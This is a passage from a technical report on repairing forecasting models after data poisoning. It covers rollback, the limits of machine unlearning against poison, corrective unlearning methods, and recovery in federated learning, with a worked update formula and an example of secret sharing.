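- the number of events from each identity in each training set;
- the recent connection records, from which it can build a new training set without the adversarial devices;
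- the version of the detector that filtered each training set.

The event counts show which models the attack reached. A list of identities alone would not be enough, because a hijacked phone may have behaved normally for years before the attack. If an identity contributed 11 events to April's data and 1,400 to May's, April's model is probably safe. The counts also reveal much less about a customer than a stored history of journeys would.

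The detector belongs on the list because one trained since the attack began could let the same devices into the next training set.

Keeping old models may have legal consequences. *Hard to Forget* (2021), a study of attacks on data deletion, cites legal scholars who argue that a trained model could itself count as personal data. If so, an archive of old models might fall under the same rules as the customer records, and the operator would need to limit how long it keeps them.

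Rollback can also look like a failure on the operator's dashboard. In the earlier example, restoring the old model while the jumping phones are still connected would lower total accuracy from 80% to 46%, even though forecasts for customers improve. The operator should therefore judge the change by accuracy on trusted devices. The operator could also block the phones it has identified, which Al Atiiq and colleagues mention but do not study.

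### Removing known records from a trained model

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training set. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data without retraining from scratch. *Exact* unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the records, while *approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing model, with a slightly different result.

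The evidence for using machine unlearning against poisoning is discouraging, although the technique seems well suited to it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) trained models on clean and poisoned data together, then gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned records. This is the most favourable case, because a real operator would rarely have a complete list. A successful method should have produced a model like one trained only on the clean data. Across several attacks and types of model, existing methods often left the attacker's effect in place. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

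Later work has mostly confirmed this. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning methods, also assumed that the model's owner had found all the poison. Its results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. On CIFAR-10, one method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000.

*The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that even when all the training data was clean, slightly altered inputs could reveal differences between a model after unlearning and one retrained from scratch. *Position* (2026), a critique of how language-model researchers use the term "unlearning", treats poisoning as an especially informative test of whether unlearning has worked. A model can stop reproducing a deleted text but keep habits it learned from it. A poisoned record matters only through the behaviour it causes, so testing with poisoned records shows whether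 that behaviour has gone.

Retraining is also a problem when the operator has found only some of the adversarial records. If an operator finds 45 of the 50 jumping identities, the remaining five still produce about 7,100 events, or 6% of the total, down from 39%. That share would probably do little harm in the jump attack, but it could be more than enough for a backdoor.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* defines this as a separate problem, in which the owner of a live model knows only a small part of the corrupted data and wants to undo the effect of all of it. The known examples have to show the method what the unknown ones did to the model. Researchers have tried several approaches:

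- Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, adapted an existing unlearning method so that unusual records distort it less. The average loss of accuracy from unlearning fell from 5.68% to 1.41%.
- *Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to trace more of the poisoned records first. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affected a prediction.
- *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) accepts that some poison will remain in the data. It adds new parameters to the model, steers the effect of the corrupted records into them and then deletes them.

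These methods are for neural networks, but the mobility models in the Lund studies were mostly forests of decision trees. Unlearning is also less useful when training is fast. The recommended 60-minute search tried many candidates, so refitting the chosen one should take only a fraction of that time. An operator that knows which devices to remove can refit without them and get an exact result. Approximate unlearning makes more sense for a large neural network that takes days to train.

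Attackers can slow unlearning, which reduces its speed advantage over full retraining. *Hard to Forget* describes attackers who submit records designed to make deletions slower and later ask the company to delete them.

Splitting the training data by identity reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. To remove one device from a system of 15 models, the operator retrains only the model that used its records. To remove 50 adversarial identities, the operator would have to retrain nearly all 15. With 500 models, the operator would have to retrain about 48 on average, roughly a tenth of the work of retraining them all.

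### Repairing a model trained across many sites

An operator may use federated learning to train one model across several regions. In each round, every site calculates an update from its own data, and the system combines the updates into a new shared model. If a site turns out to have been malicious, the simplest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Retraining can take hundreds of rounds and requires every other site to be available again.

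*PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes later methods that avoid most of this work. In the earliest, a central server stored the shared model and every site's update from each round, then replayed the training without the malicious sites and estimated what the others would have sent. A later version stored less and rolled back to a suitable earlier model before replaying.

The estimate starts from the site's old update and corrects it for the change in the shared model:

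$$\hat{g}_t \approx g_t + H_t\,(\hat{w}_t - w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the original shared model in round $t$, $g_t$ is the update the site sent in that round, and $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered model. $H_t$ is an estimate of how quickly the update changes as the model changes. For example, if a model has one parameter and $w_t = 2.0$, $g_t = 0.5$, $H_t = 3$ and $\hat{w}_t = 1.9$, the estimated update is 0.5 + 3 × (1.9 − 2.0) = 0.2. Errors in these estimates build up over many rounds, so Li and colleagues ask the sites for exact updates at the start, at regular intervals and at the end.

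Storing the history of each site's updates takes space and creates a privacy risk. For a model with a million parameters of four bytes each, the updates from 20 sites over 200 rounds would fill 16 gigabytes. An attacker may be able to reconstruct parts of a site's data from its updates.

Li and colleagues designed a system with no central server, in which the sites protect their updates by *secret sharing*. To hide the number 7, for example, a site picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives out points on the line 7 + 3*x*. One site gets 10 (for *x* = 1) and another gets 13 (for *x* = 2). Together they can work out the line and find its value at *x* = 0, which is 7, but neither can do so alone. In their simulations, the recovered model was comparable to a fully retrained one and took much less time.

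All these methods remove whole sites, which does not suit the jump attack well. If the phones jump between stations in one region, that region's site is not malicious and only its data is bad. Removing the site would also remove the data of every customer who lives there. The site should delete the adversarial devices from its own records and recalculate its updates, while the other sites' updates come from the stored history. The site would need to have kept its connection records for as long as the shared history goes back.
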